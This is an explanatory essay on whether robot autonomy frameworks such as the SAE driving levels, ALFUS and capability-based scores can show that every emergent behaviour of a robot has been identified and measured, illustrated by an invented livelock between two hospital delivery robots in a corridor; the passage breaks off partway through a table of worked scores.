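# Can autonomy frameworks show that every emergent behaviour of a robot has been identified and measured?

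## What the question asks

An autonomy framework assigns a robot a level or score for the degree to which it can do its work without human help. Such frameworks exist for cars, drones, ships and spacecraft, and many of them rate the robot against a list of tasks or abilities. Robots also do things that are not on any such list. For example, two robots that each work as designed can block a corridor between them. Engineers call a behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of parts, robots or surroundings and nobody has designed it into any one of them. The question is whether an autonomy framework can show that engineers have identified and measured every emergent behaviour of a robot.

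### The basic terms

Roboticists use the word "autonomy" loosely. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found that 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those autonomy meant, at least in part, the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator. In this sense, a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided has a good deal of autonomy, while a robot steered remotely by a person has almost none.

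A robot that runs without an operator may still be automated rather than autonomous. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, distinguishes the two. A robot in an assembly plant may need no help all day, but it counts as automated because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do. An autonomous system receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Designers use autonomy when there are too many variations to program a response to each, and this variety also makes it hard to list in advance what the robot will do.

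A *behaviour* is a recognisable pattern in what a robot does over time in a given environment. The definition includes the environment because the same software can produce different patterns in different buildings. Leahy and colleagues illustrate this with the work of Valentino Braitenberg, who showed in the 1980s how quite simple machines can behave in seemingly complex ways by interacting with their surroundings. Engineers also use "behaviour" for the software meant to produce the pattern. This can be confusing, because software without errors can still produce a pattern that surprises the person who wrote it. A *capability* is a coordinated set of behaviours that performs one function, such as localisation (working out where the robot is) or path planning.

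The *specification* is the written statement of what a robot must, may and must not do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of verification researchers, includes a case study of a spacecraft arm that grasps debris. The arm's specification has 20 requirements, such as choosing a grasp point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Many specifications guarantee a result only if certain conditions hold beforehand. For example, a specification might guarantee that a robot will stop within half a metre if the floor is dry. On a wet floor the guarantee no longer applies, and the specification doesn't cover what happens instead.

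Assumptions about the surroundings make up the *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which a robot is meant to work. Car makers call this the operational design domain and include conditions such as geography, time of day, weather and type of road. Leahy and colleagues would like to extend the idea to robots in other places, such as people's homes, where conditions vary in ways that are harder to write down than the features of a road.

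### What an autonomy framework is for

The driving levels of SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, are probably the most familiar framework. roboticlab.eu's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a teaching page, explains them in plain words. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car helps with single functions such as cruise control. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stand ready to take over. At Level 3 the driver may watch a film until the car asks for help. A Level 4 car needs no help within a limited area or set of circumstances, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. (Other frameworks arrive at their ratings by quite different arithmetic.)

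SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) lists four uses for its levels. They clarify the human driver's role, help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers, give engineers a framework for writing specifications and technical requirements, and provide a shorthand. The shorthand makes it possible to compare products, because any two cars at Level 2 make the same basic demand on their drivers, whoever built them.

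Autonomy levels are already linked to rules. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for determining each system's level under SAE's definitions, and the road safety agency NHTSA was to tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's report at the time, *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. A level establishes whether the human or the machine is responsible for sensing, deciding and acting in given conditions, which roboticlab.eu calls the "expectation function". Certification and liability are then based on that division of responsibility.

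These purposes do not include listing everything the vehicle does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) even leaves out systems that only warn the driver of hazards, because they neither take over any of the driving nor change the driver's role. Two Level 4 shuttles can behave very differently when each meets another of the same model at a narrow gate. SAE designed the scale to describe how driving is divided between the driver and the system, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. Problems arise when a buyer or a regulator reads a high level as evidence that somebody knows everything the machine will do.

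### Two robots in a corridor

The following example is invented. A hospital buys a fleet of identical robots to carry medicines and linen. Each robot has four programmed behaviours:

- drive to a goal
- keep clear of obstacles
- give way to people and other robots
- return to charge

The operating domain is the hospital's corridors, with people, beds and other robots in them. The specification requires that the robot never touches a person or an object, gives way where there is no room for two, and reaches its charger before the battery runs flat. The makers have tested all four behaviours, and they all work.

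One night two of the robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends. Each detects the other, backs off to let it pass, finds the way clear and sets off again, only to meet the other once more. Because they run the same software with the same delays, neither gets ahead of the other, and nobody can get a bed through while they repeat the cycle. A small difference in timing may or may not free them after a few rounds.

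No line of code describes this standoff or instructs a robot to block the corridor. The standoff would disappear if one robot were removed or the corridor were a metre wider, so it belongs to the arrangement of two robots and a corridor, not to either robot alone. That makes it emergent in the sense given above, though researchers have rival definitions.

Robots are in *deadlock* when they block one another and none can move, and in *livelock* when, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes it, they keep reacting to one another without making progress. The corridor standoff is a livelock, and it can happen without either robot making a mistake. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) notes that moves which are feasible and safe in the immediate situation can still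 end in deadlock or livelock.

The robots lack an agreed order. At a corridor that admits one robot at a time, N robots can pass in N! different orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), which is 2 for two robots and 120 for five. With two robots, either order would work, but robots that cannot communicate have to infer from each other's movements which one will go first. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) addresses this problem.

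A case similar to the invented one happened in October 2026 in Balashikha, near Moscow, when two delivery robots met on a narrow pavement and stopped bumper to bumper. The regional newspaper Подмосковье сегодня, in *«Первая авария будущего»* ("The first accident of the future"), said that both had tried to give way at once and had no room to manoeuvre. This explanation was the newspaper's own. It quoted only a general statement from Yandex, a developer of such robots, that the software trains in a simulator and has driven there for more than 4,000 years.

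A month earlier, at least a dozen Coco delivery robots had jammed a pavement in Chicago. The company told reporters that several had received new routes at the same moment while leaving their station, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*. The resident who filmed the jam said, "maybe they're not designed to work that way, but they are working that way".

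Open-RMF, free software that coordinates robots from different makers, grew out of a 2018 effort to let cleaning, delivery and security robots share space in Singapore's hospitals, according to Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*. In *Suboptimal lane sharing between multiple robots*, mxgrey, one of its developers, warns that robots that never collide may still block each other in a doorway and be unable to resolve it without a system that negotiates traffic between them. A well-informed buyer might therefore have foreseen the corridor standoff, but behaviours that no developer has yet warned about are harder to foresee.

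### Identification and measurement

The question combines two claims that need different evidence. *Identification* means that the list of the robot's behaviours includes every emergent one. *Measurement* means that each emergent behaviour has a defined quantity and that somebody has obtained a value for it.

Suppose the night porters have reported the standoff and the engineers have put it on the list. Then a manager asks how bad it is. The engineers could count standoffs or add up the time the corridor was blocked. If one ward has twenty standoffs of ten seconds each and another has one of fifteen minutes, the first ward is worse by count and the second by total time (200 seconds against 900). The engineers would also have to decide when a standoff begins, because two robots that back off once and then pass have followed the specification. Until somebody makes these choices, the hospital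 has identified the behaviour but has not measured it.

The hospital could also measure a behaviour without identifying it. Suppose it logs how long every delivery takes, and the average rises from six minutes to nine after a second batch of robots arrives. Standoffs contribute to that figure, but nobody has seen one, and the managers blame the lifts. Delivery time is not strictly a measure of standoffs, because it also includes detours and delays in crowded corridors. If the robots also logged every reversal of direction, that count would follow the standoffs closely, but an engineer could still take it for a sign of faulty wheel sensors. The hospital would then have a quantity and a value but no recognised behaviour to attach them to, and it might well spend money on the wrong repair.

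Of the two gaps, a missing metric is easier to find, because an auditor can check the list for behaviours without one. That check cannot reveal a behaviour that is missing from the list. A framework therefore cannot show that every emergent behaviour has a measurement without first showing that the list is complete. A list might be complete by luck, but showing that it is complete requires grounds for believing that nothing is missing.

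### Why such behaviour slips past the usual checks

Engineers check a robot in two ways. *Verification* means checking whether the robot meets its specification; NASA describes product verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements. *Validation* means checking whether the specification describes what people needed. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", and GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions.

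The robots in the corridor pass verification. They touch nobody, they give way, if anything too readily, and they will leave for the charger in time. Leahy and colleagues describe several ways to verify a system, including logical proof about the system itself, proof about a simplified model of it, and large numbers of simulated tests. All of these check the robot against its requirements, and no requirement covers a standoff.

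Verification misses a standoff between two robots in a corridor because no requirement covers it. Validation ought to do better, because a blocked corridor does not meet a hospital's need to have its medicines delivered. In practice, though, people validate a robot by trying it out. If the trial uses one robot on one ward, or two robots that never meet in a narrow place, nobody sees a standoff or thinks to ask about one.

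An obvious reply is that the specification was poor and should have said that every delivery must arrive within ten minutes. This would help, since the standoff would then break a rule. But the verifiers would catch the breach only if their tests or their model put two robots into a narrow corridor. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, writes the difficulty as a small formula. Let A||B stand for A and B running together, and let ⊢ mean "guarantees". Engineers may establish both

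A||B ⊢ P and A||C ⊢ Q

and still find that A||B||C does not guarantee P, because C affects the dealings between A and B in a way that nobody considered. Take A as a robot, B as the narrow corridor and C as a second robot. The first robot gets through the corridor in time when it is alone (P), and the two robots keep a safe distance when they meet in an open hall (Q). With all three together the delivery is late, although each robot still does what its makers tested it to do. And the broken rule would only report a late delivery. Somebody would still have to find out why.

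*Mind the gaps* (Simon Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Slides from Fraunhofer IKS (2022), a German research institute, attribute the gap to an unpredictable operating domain, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The last cause is easy to see in a hospital, where two porters who meet in a corridor settle who goes first with a nod, and nobody has had to write down how. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect "reasonable" conduct of one another but find it very difficult to turn that expectation into requirements for a machine, even though verification depends on precise and complete requirements.

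Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still list gaps to close before the safety case for AI-based autonomous systems can match that for conventional ones, and Farrell and colleagues call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. The hospital can easily resolve its standoff by adding a rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first. Verifiers can then check that rule, but the hospital could write it only after somebody had found the two robots in the corridor.

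## What counts as an emergent behaviour

Whether a list of emergent behaviours is complete depends on the definition of "emergent", and researchers disagree about that definition. The corridor standoff is emergent if the term covers anything that arises from the interaction between two robots and a corridor. Under a second definition, it stops being emergent once the engineers understand it. A third includes it because no requirement mentions it, and a fourth may exclude it altogether.

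### Behaviour that only a simulation can predict

The most exact definition comes from a philosophy paper, *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997). It applies to a system made of small parts, whose states are called *microstates*. A *macrostate* is a larger pattern that consists entirely of microstates, as a traffic jam consists of cars and their positions. The *microdynamic* is the rule that determines how the microstates change from one moment to the next. The *external conditions* are the system's starting state and anything that later reaches it from outside, including chance events. A macrostate is *weakly emergent* if and only if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

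Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. One pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows and scatters debris for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable arrangement that fits into 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to play the game for 1,103 steps. Three living cells in a row, however, flip between a horizontal and a vertical line, returning to the original pattern every two steps. That flipping is not weakly emergent, because anyone can work out what the grid will look like at step one million without playing the game that far.

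A behaviour that can be predicted by a shortcut is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found the shortcut. Bedau argues that without a shortcut, even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps of the simulation. People can hardly ever prove that no shortcut exists. Bedau knows of no such proof for the R pentomino and relies on the evidence that nobody has predicted its behaviour without simulation. He also accepts that the definition is very broad. For example, a knife's ability to slice bread may well be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules.

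Weak emergence differs from *strong emergence*, in which the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from anything the parts do. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no thriving research that uses it. Engineers don't need it either. For example, a complete record of the motors and software of the two robots in the corridor would account for every reversal.

### Behaviour that surprises an observer

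Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, were worried about overuse of the word. When a bank's accounting program does something odd, they note, the programmer gets out the debugger. When a group of simulated creatures does something odd, researchers may write down "emergent behavior" and move on without looking for the cause. They proposed a test with three conditions:

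1. **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes what the running system does as a whole, in a different language L2.
3. **Surprise.** The link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

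A "language" here is roughly a vocabulary. For a robot, L1 might contain sensor readings and motor commands, while L2 might contain phrases such as "follows the wall". People are easily surprised, so the test depends on how long the surprise lasts, or how hard the observer must work to connect the two descriptions.

Ronald and colleagues applied the test to a robot with two programmed behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it drive along walls. The AI researcher Luc Steels had called the wall-following emergent because neither program used the category "equal distance from the wall". Ronald and colleagues disagreed, since anyone who knows the two programs can readily work out the result. They also considered simulated birds that each steer by three rules (avoid crowding, match the neighbours' heading, stay near the neighbours). The flock can split around an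 obstacle and rejoin. This behaviour passed the test when it first appeared in 1987, but they suggest it may no longer surprise anyone because the technique has become so common in computer graphics.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to robotics with two imaginary machines. A mail cart follows lines painted on an office floor, and its engineer can predict everything it is supposed to do. A rubbish-collecting robot gets its control program from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. In trials the robot clears 72% of the rubbish. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because the designer expects the robot to work but cannot fully explain how it does. They recommend a strict review of the testing before any product that uses such technology goes on sale. This is sensible advice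 about how much to test, but it gives testers little guidance on what to look for.

### Behaviour of the whole that no part has

Many roboticists use a simpler definition. In *Emergent Behaviours In Autonomous Robots*, Hutt, Warwick and Goodhew (2007) call a behaviour emergent when it is not explicitly specified in the simple system that produces it. Their examples from nature are flocking birds, herding cattle and shoaling fish. A single bird cannot split around a tree and join up again, so only the flock can behave this way. Similarly, a swarm, which is a group of robots that act on local rules without central control, can behave in ways that a single robot cannot.

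This definition must also require that the behaviour come from the way the parts affect one another. Otherwise, the combined weight of ten 50-kilogram robots would wrongly count as emergent, because no single robot weighs 500 kilograms. The corridor standoff is emergent in this narrower sense, which is the one engineers most often need.

Whether a behaviour counts as emergent also depends on what we take the parts to be. *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (Ryan, 2007) argues that explaining emergence by "levels" has led to confusion. It instead defines emergent properties by comparing the scope of a description of the whole with the scope of a description of the parts. Scope is roughly how much of the world a description takes in. For robots, the engineer chooses the scope. A standoff between two robots in a corridor can't appear in a description of one robot alone, but it can appear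 in a description of both robots and the corridor.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

The remaining definition compares the robot's behaviour with its written requirements. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) discusses a self-driving vehicle that makes deliveries around a factory and its yard. People watching the vehicle may notice that it sometimes repeats a path so precisely that its wheels wear away the floor or the grass. A human driver would vary the path slightly between trips, which would spread the wear. The vehicle still makes its deliveries without hitting anything, and nobody thought to write a requirement about damage to the floor or grass.

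Harel and colleagues want tools that can identify behaviours "not mentioned in the specification and testing procedures as required, forbidden or allowed". Such behaviours may be useful as well as harmful. Once somebody notices that a vehicle is wearing down the grass by repeating the same paths, its makers could randomise the paths or list the surfaces it supports, but they could also use its predictability in another part of the system. The same vehicle might splash people when it drives through a puddle, or startle them by arriving silently beside them.

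Recording such a discovery is difficult. Harel and colleagues point out that it is not clear how to write a formal version of a trouble ticket for a pattern that a person noticed but the specification did not include. Automating the search is harder still, because a test for unexpected behaviour would seem to require a specification of behaviour that nobody expected.

### Five hard cases

The definitions often agree on easy examples, so it helps to test them on harder ones. The first is flocking that a designer wants and writes rules to produce. The second is an ordinary software bug, in which a wrong sign in the battery calculation makes a hospital robot leave for its charger too late and run out of power. It serves as a control, because most people would not call it emergent. The corridor standoff and the worn grass are the third and fourth cases, and a fifth comes from machine learning.

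*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that controls many kinds of robot and learned largely from recordings of robots at work. The developers had collected most of their laundry-folding recordings with small, light two-armed robots and none with a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms. The network still succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with the UR5e arms. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts by remote control. Operators of the small robots often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but with the UR5e arms the network gripped vertically, which suits the larger arms better.

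The developers ran these tests on their own model, but their surprise seems genuine. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), uses the words "to our surprise" about the folding. The announcement also shows how hard it can be to establish that a skill is untrained. The developers asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. It completed part of the task with only that instruction, and did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching. After a long search for where it had learned what an air fryer was, the developers found two recordings of a robot closing one and some material in a public dataset.

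The table applies each definition to the five cases.

| Case | Derivable only by simulation | Surprises an informed observer | Belongs only to the whole | Not in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking designed on purpose | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes in 1987, arguably not now | Yes | No, the designer requires it |
| Corridor standoff | No if the robots match exactly; perhaps if their timing varies | Yes at first, but not for long | Yes | Yes |
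| Path wear | Probably not | Only briefly | Yes, if the ground counts as a part | Yes |
| Software bug (battery) | No | No | No | No, the specification forbids it |
| Shirt folding on an untrained robot | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes | Depends on what counts as a part | The folding no, the vertical grip yes |

The standoff is weakest as an example of emergence when the two robots are exactly alike and start at equal distances, because an engineer can then predict it without a simulation. Each round ends where it began, so the robots will repeat it for ever, like the three flipping cells in the Game of Life. A simulation becomes necessary, if at all, only when small variations in timing make it hard to predict how many rounds will pass before one robot gets through. A behaviour that is easy to derive can still block a hospital corridor if nobody has tried to derive it.

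Path wear has a similar explanation. Anyone who knows how precisely the vehicle repeats its path can roughly estimate the damage by multiplying the number of trips by the wear per trip, so an informed observer would be surprised only briefly, if at all. The definition based on the specification most clearly counts this wear as emergent, and the owner of the grass would want to know about it.

Every definition excludes the battery bug, but a different bug could qualify. If the wrong sign made the robot turn in a circle before each delivery, and no requirement mentioned circles, the turning would count as unspecified behaviour. The folding robot's behaviour was only partly specified, because the developers required a folded shirt but nobody asked for a vertical grip. Whether any of its parts folds shirts depends on what counts as a part. No single unit of the network does, but if the parts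 are the skills it learned, one of them is folding shirts with another robot.

### What the definitions do to the word "all"

The claim that engineers have identified all of a robot's emergent behaviours changes its meaning with each definition.

If a behaviour is emergent when it can be derived only by simulation, then the robot, its surroundings and everything that will happen to them determine which emergent behaviours will occur, whatever the engineers know. But the engineers can identify them all only by running the system, or a faithful simulation of it, for every starting state and every sequence of outside events. Even then the list would be unmanageable, because Bedau accepts that endless arbitrary patterns qualify. These would include the number of times a robot's left wheel turns in a given week, so somebody has to decide which patterns matter.

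Philosophers also dispute whether the set is fixed. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that weak emergence can only concern what people know, not how the world is. If Wilson is right, this set too would change as knowledge grows. The dispute makes little practical difference to an engineer, because even on Bedau's view nobody can identify the set just by inspecting the design.

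Under the emergence test, the set of emergent behaviours shrinks as observers learn, so a manufacturer could reduce its robot's emergent behaviours by hiring better engineers, without changing the robot. The test also requires an observer to have seen and described the behaviour, so a standoff that nobody has witnessed cannot pass. In that sense people have identified every emergent behaviour as soon as it qualifies, which makes the claim of completeness true by definition. Even so, a standoff that nobody has seen before could still block a hospital corridor.

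Which behaviours belong only to the whole depends on where the engineers draw the system's boundary, not on an observer's feelings. A list that is complete for one robot on an empty floor may omit everything that two robots do together. Extending the boundary to the ground adds path wear to the list, and including people adds the vehicle's effect of startling pedestrians. A claim about all emergent behaviours therefore has to state which robots and surroundings it covers.

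If "emergent" means absent from the specification, then which behaviours are emergent depends on how much the specification covers. Two identical robots would have different emergent behaviours if one came with ten pages of requirements and the other with a hundred. Adding the sentence "The robot must not do anything that this document does not require or allow" would leave no emergent behaviours at all, because the specification would now forbid every behaviour it didn't list. The robot would still wear out the grass, and the new sentence would not help anyone find the damage, though it might help settle who pays for it.

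The most useful definition of emergent behaviour for an autonomy framework is probably behaviour that arises from the interaction of stated parts and that the specification does not cover. This definition includes the standoff and the worn grass, but excludes the battery bug and the flocking that a designer specified.

### Measuring emergence itself

An emergent behaviour can be quite simple to measure once it is defined. In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Bedau suggests counting a starting pattern as one that "quickly spawns a glider" if, within 100 steps, it produces a glider that lasts at least 12 steps. Anyone can then estimate how often this happens by running many random starting patterns.

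Some researchers want to measure something else, namely how emergent a pattern is. One approach treats weak emergence as a matter of degree and asks how much simulation a derivation needs. Another uses information theory. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) gives a practical test that compares how well a feature of the whole predicts its own future with how well the separate parts predict it. In its simplest form the calculation is

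Ψ = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X¹ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) + I(X²ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xⁿₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here X¹ to Xⁿ are the states of the n parts, V is a feature of the whole computed from those states, and t and t+1 are successive moments. I(A ; B) is the *mutual information* between A and B, the number of bits we learn about B by knowing A. If Ψ is greater than zero, the whole contains information about its own future that the parts, taken one at a time, do not.

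Suppose two robots spend the night moving between rooms A and B. Each robot's room at any minute looks like the result of a coin toss, but on half of all nights the two are always together, and on the other half they are always apart. Let V be whether they are together or apart. Knowing V now reveals V a minute later, which gives 1 bit of information. One robot's room reveals nothing about whether the two will be together, so each robot contributes 0 bits and Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

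*Reconciling emergences* applies the method to the Game of Life and to the simulated birds. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this line of work, reports that the flock's centre of mass predicts its own movement better than the individual birds' behaviour can explain. The review also covers applications to brain recordings from macaques and humans. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) cites one competing measure, which is based on Granger causality, a statistical method for testing whether the past of one series of data helps to predict another.

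A positive Ψ confirms emergence, but a negative Ψ does not rule it out. Suppose ten robots spend the whole night together, in either room A or room B, and let V be the room they are in. The current value of V predicts its later value perfectly, which provides 1 bit of information, but each robot's position also predicts V perfectly. The calculation therefore subtracts the same bit ten times and gives Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. This repeated subtraction can hide a real group effect elsewhere in the system.

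The size of Ψ also doesn't show how important a behaviour is. A harmless pattern of movement may score a full bit, more than a standoff that delays a patient's medicine. Engineers also have to choose V before they can calculate Ψ. They could set V to "the corridor is blocked" and apply the formula to the hospital's logs, but they would first need to suspect that robots block corridors. If the robots did so only once a month, the logs would probably contain too few cases for a reliable estimate.

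## What autonomy frameworks measure and what they leave out

In many autonomy frameworks, an assessor divides the robot's work into a list of tasks or capabilities, gives each one a value, and combines the values into a level or score. An emergent behaviour can affect the result only if it is on the list or changes the value of something that is. The standoff between two hospital robots in a narrow corridor is a good test case because each robot does everything on its own list correctly.

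### Missions, surroundings and human help

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began holding workshops on how to describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out what the participants had agreed on after 17 workshops and many matters on which they had not agreed.

They define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in order to reach the goals people give it. They did not want a washing machine to count as highly autonomous merely because it needs no help during a wash. ALFUS therefore has three axes:

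- *Human independence* covers how much of the mission time operators spend interacting with the robot, how much of the plan they prepare for it, and how heavy their workload is.
- *Mission complexity* covers the number of subtasks and skills, the decisions involved, the degree of collaboration, and how much the robot must plan as it goes along.
- *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, weather, obstacles, traffic, radio interference and anything else in the surroundings that makes the job harder.

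Each axis runs from 0 to 10. On the human-independence axis, 0 means remote control and 10 means people hardly interact with the robot. At level 4, a person approves the robot's decisions and interacts with it 36% to 65% of the time.

One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of choices open to a robot by the number that are correct. The ratio is 1 in the middle of a large flat field, where every move is correct, and infinite where no move is correct. This measure is awkward to use in the hospital corridor, where each robot can advance or back off and either choice is correct only if the other robot makes the opposite one. Nobody can count one robot's correct choices without knowing what the other robot will do.

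To rate a mission, an assessor breaks it down into tasks, subtasks and basic skills, scores the lowest items on every metric, and averages upwards. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a military reconnaissance mission. One of its subtasks scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, so its combined score is

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The formula divides the weighted sum by the number of metrics rather than by the total weight, so a subtask with full marks on both metrics would score 11 on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues had not decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and they recommended using only weights of 0 and 1 for the time being.

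The averaging also rests on the assumption that executing all the subtasks completes the task above them, which Huang and colleagues make in their guidance on breaking tasks down. This assumption fails for the hospital robots. Both robots keep clear of obstacles and give way as they should, but the linen doesn't arrive. If "keep clear" scores 8 and "give way" scores 6, the average is 7 whether or not the two behaviours combine to block a corridor.

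ALFUS does come close to emergent behaviour in places. Its factors for environmental complexity include *stigmergy*, which here means changes that the robot's own actions make to its surroundings. Grass worn away by a delivery vehicle repeating its path would count. Its factors for mission complexity include the need to synchronise events and behaviours. But these factors describe how hard a job is, not what the robot does while attempting it. A hospital with narrow corridors and a large fleet might get a high complexity rating, which could prompt a careful assessor to look for trouble but wouldn't help them decide what sort to look for.

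### What ALFUS left open

roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels* lists five things for which ALFUS provides no tools. Assessors have no agreed way to decompose tasks, no means of testing all possible missions and subtasks, no way to assess how the metrics depend on one another, no standard scoring scales, and no method of combining the metrics into a final level. Huang and colleagues had raised most of these problems themselves.

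The lack of an agreed way to break down tasks matters most for emergent behaviour. Huang and colleagues accept that the same task may break down differently for systems with different capabilities, but two assessors might also disagree about a single robot. One might divide a linen delivery into driving, avoiding obstacles, giving way and recharging, while another might add "share a narrow corridor with a second robot". An assessor who follows ALFUS could defend either list, but only the second includes a task that covers the standoff.

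Testing every mission is hardly more practical. Huang and colleagues asked whether a vehicle's autonomy level should be a weighted average over all the missions it performs. They wondered whether this would require breaking down every mission under all the required environmental conditions, and noted that the effort would be enormous.

They proposed a partial answer to the dependence between metrics. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly probably can't carry out complex tactics, however well it scores on tactics alone, so an assessor should use the lower score instead of the average. With scores of 2 and 8, the rating would be 2 instead of 5. This works when one weak ability limits another, but the corridor robots have no weak ability, so if both relevant scores are 8, the rating is still 8.

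The workshop group generally agreed that combining all three axes into a single number would be too simplistic. It also debated whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if neither needs any human help, but left the question for later. According to NIST, the project became an SAE committee in January 2008.

### Testing the components alone

*A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) instead proposes testing a ground vehicle's components on their own, without reference to any mission or environment. The results are combined into one number, the non-contextual autonomous potential (NCAP). *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) builds on the model to evaluate seven small drones. According to roboticlab.eu, NCAP rates what a system could do before anyone uses it,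 and keeps autonomy separate from success. A vehicle that fails its mission without human help has the same level as one that succeeds, so the two robots in the corridor would keep their rating all night. Testing one robot's components also can't reveal a behaviour that occurs only when two robots share a corridor.

Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) brought the mission back into the assessment in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*. They calculated how well a drone should be able to track a target at a given level of autonomy, then compared that figure with field tests. Such a comparison could expose an emergent behaviour that nobody had listed, because the robot would do worse in the field than predicted from its components. However, the calculated value is the best performance possible, so a shortfall might equally come from bad weather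 or a worn motor.

### A score built from capabilities

One of the earliest approaches, from 1991, measured autonomy by how few commands a robot received and how little data it sent for a controller to interpret. Two robots stuck in a corridor would score as highly autonomous on this measure if they exchanged no messages with anyone. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, object that this method treats all commands as equally important. They wanted to measure how well a robot does what its task requires.

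Gyagenda and Roth's framework begins with the capabilities a task requires. For a delivery service, these are localisation, motion control, path following and motion planning. Communication and object detection are classed as auxiliary, so they don't count towards the rating. A hospital that used this delivery list unchanged would therefore not rate the two capabilities its robots most need to agree on which goes first.

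Each required capability then gets two values. *Reliability* compares the spread of errors that the requirement permits with the spread that the robot actually shows:

C_rel = σ²_ref / σ²_act

Here σ² is the variance, the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. If the actual variance is greater than the permitted one, reliability is set at 0. *Responsiveness* compares response times in the same way:

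C_res = t_ref / t_act

A capability passes if both values are at least 1. From these results the assessor reads off a level between 0 and 4. Level 4 means that the robot meets the requirements everywhere in its operating domain without outside help, while at levels 1 to 3 it does so only under some conditions. Gyagenda and Roth add a *degree of autonomy* to show how far the robot exceeds the minimum. For n capabilities of equal importance, it is

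DoA = n² / [1/(C_rel,1 × C_res,1) + … + 1/(C_rel,n × C_res,n)]

A robot that only just meets every requirement scores n. Using reciprocals prevents one very strong capability from making up for several mediocre ones, because it can only reduce its own term to nearly zero.

Gyagenda and Roth demonstrate the calculation with two imaginary vehicles, A and B, in a world that contains only motorways and built-up areas. They set requirements for seven driving capabilities. For the first five, the limits and the vehicle's results are both error bounds of about 5.73 standard deviations, so the variance ratio is the square of the ratio of the bounds. The other two, object detection and path planning, are measured by success rates. A success rate of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the required 95% and 0.0196 for the 98% that vehicle A achieves in detection. The table gives vehicle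 A's figures for motorways.

| Capability | Required | Achieved | Reliability | Responsiveness | 1 / product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 1.40 m | 1.00 m | 1.96 | 1.33 | 0.383 |
| Position across the road | 0.57 m | 0.30 m | 3.61 | 1.33 | 0.208 |
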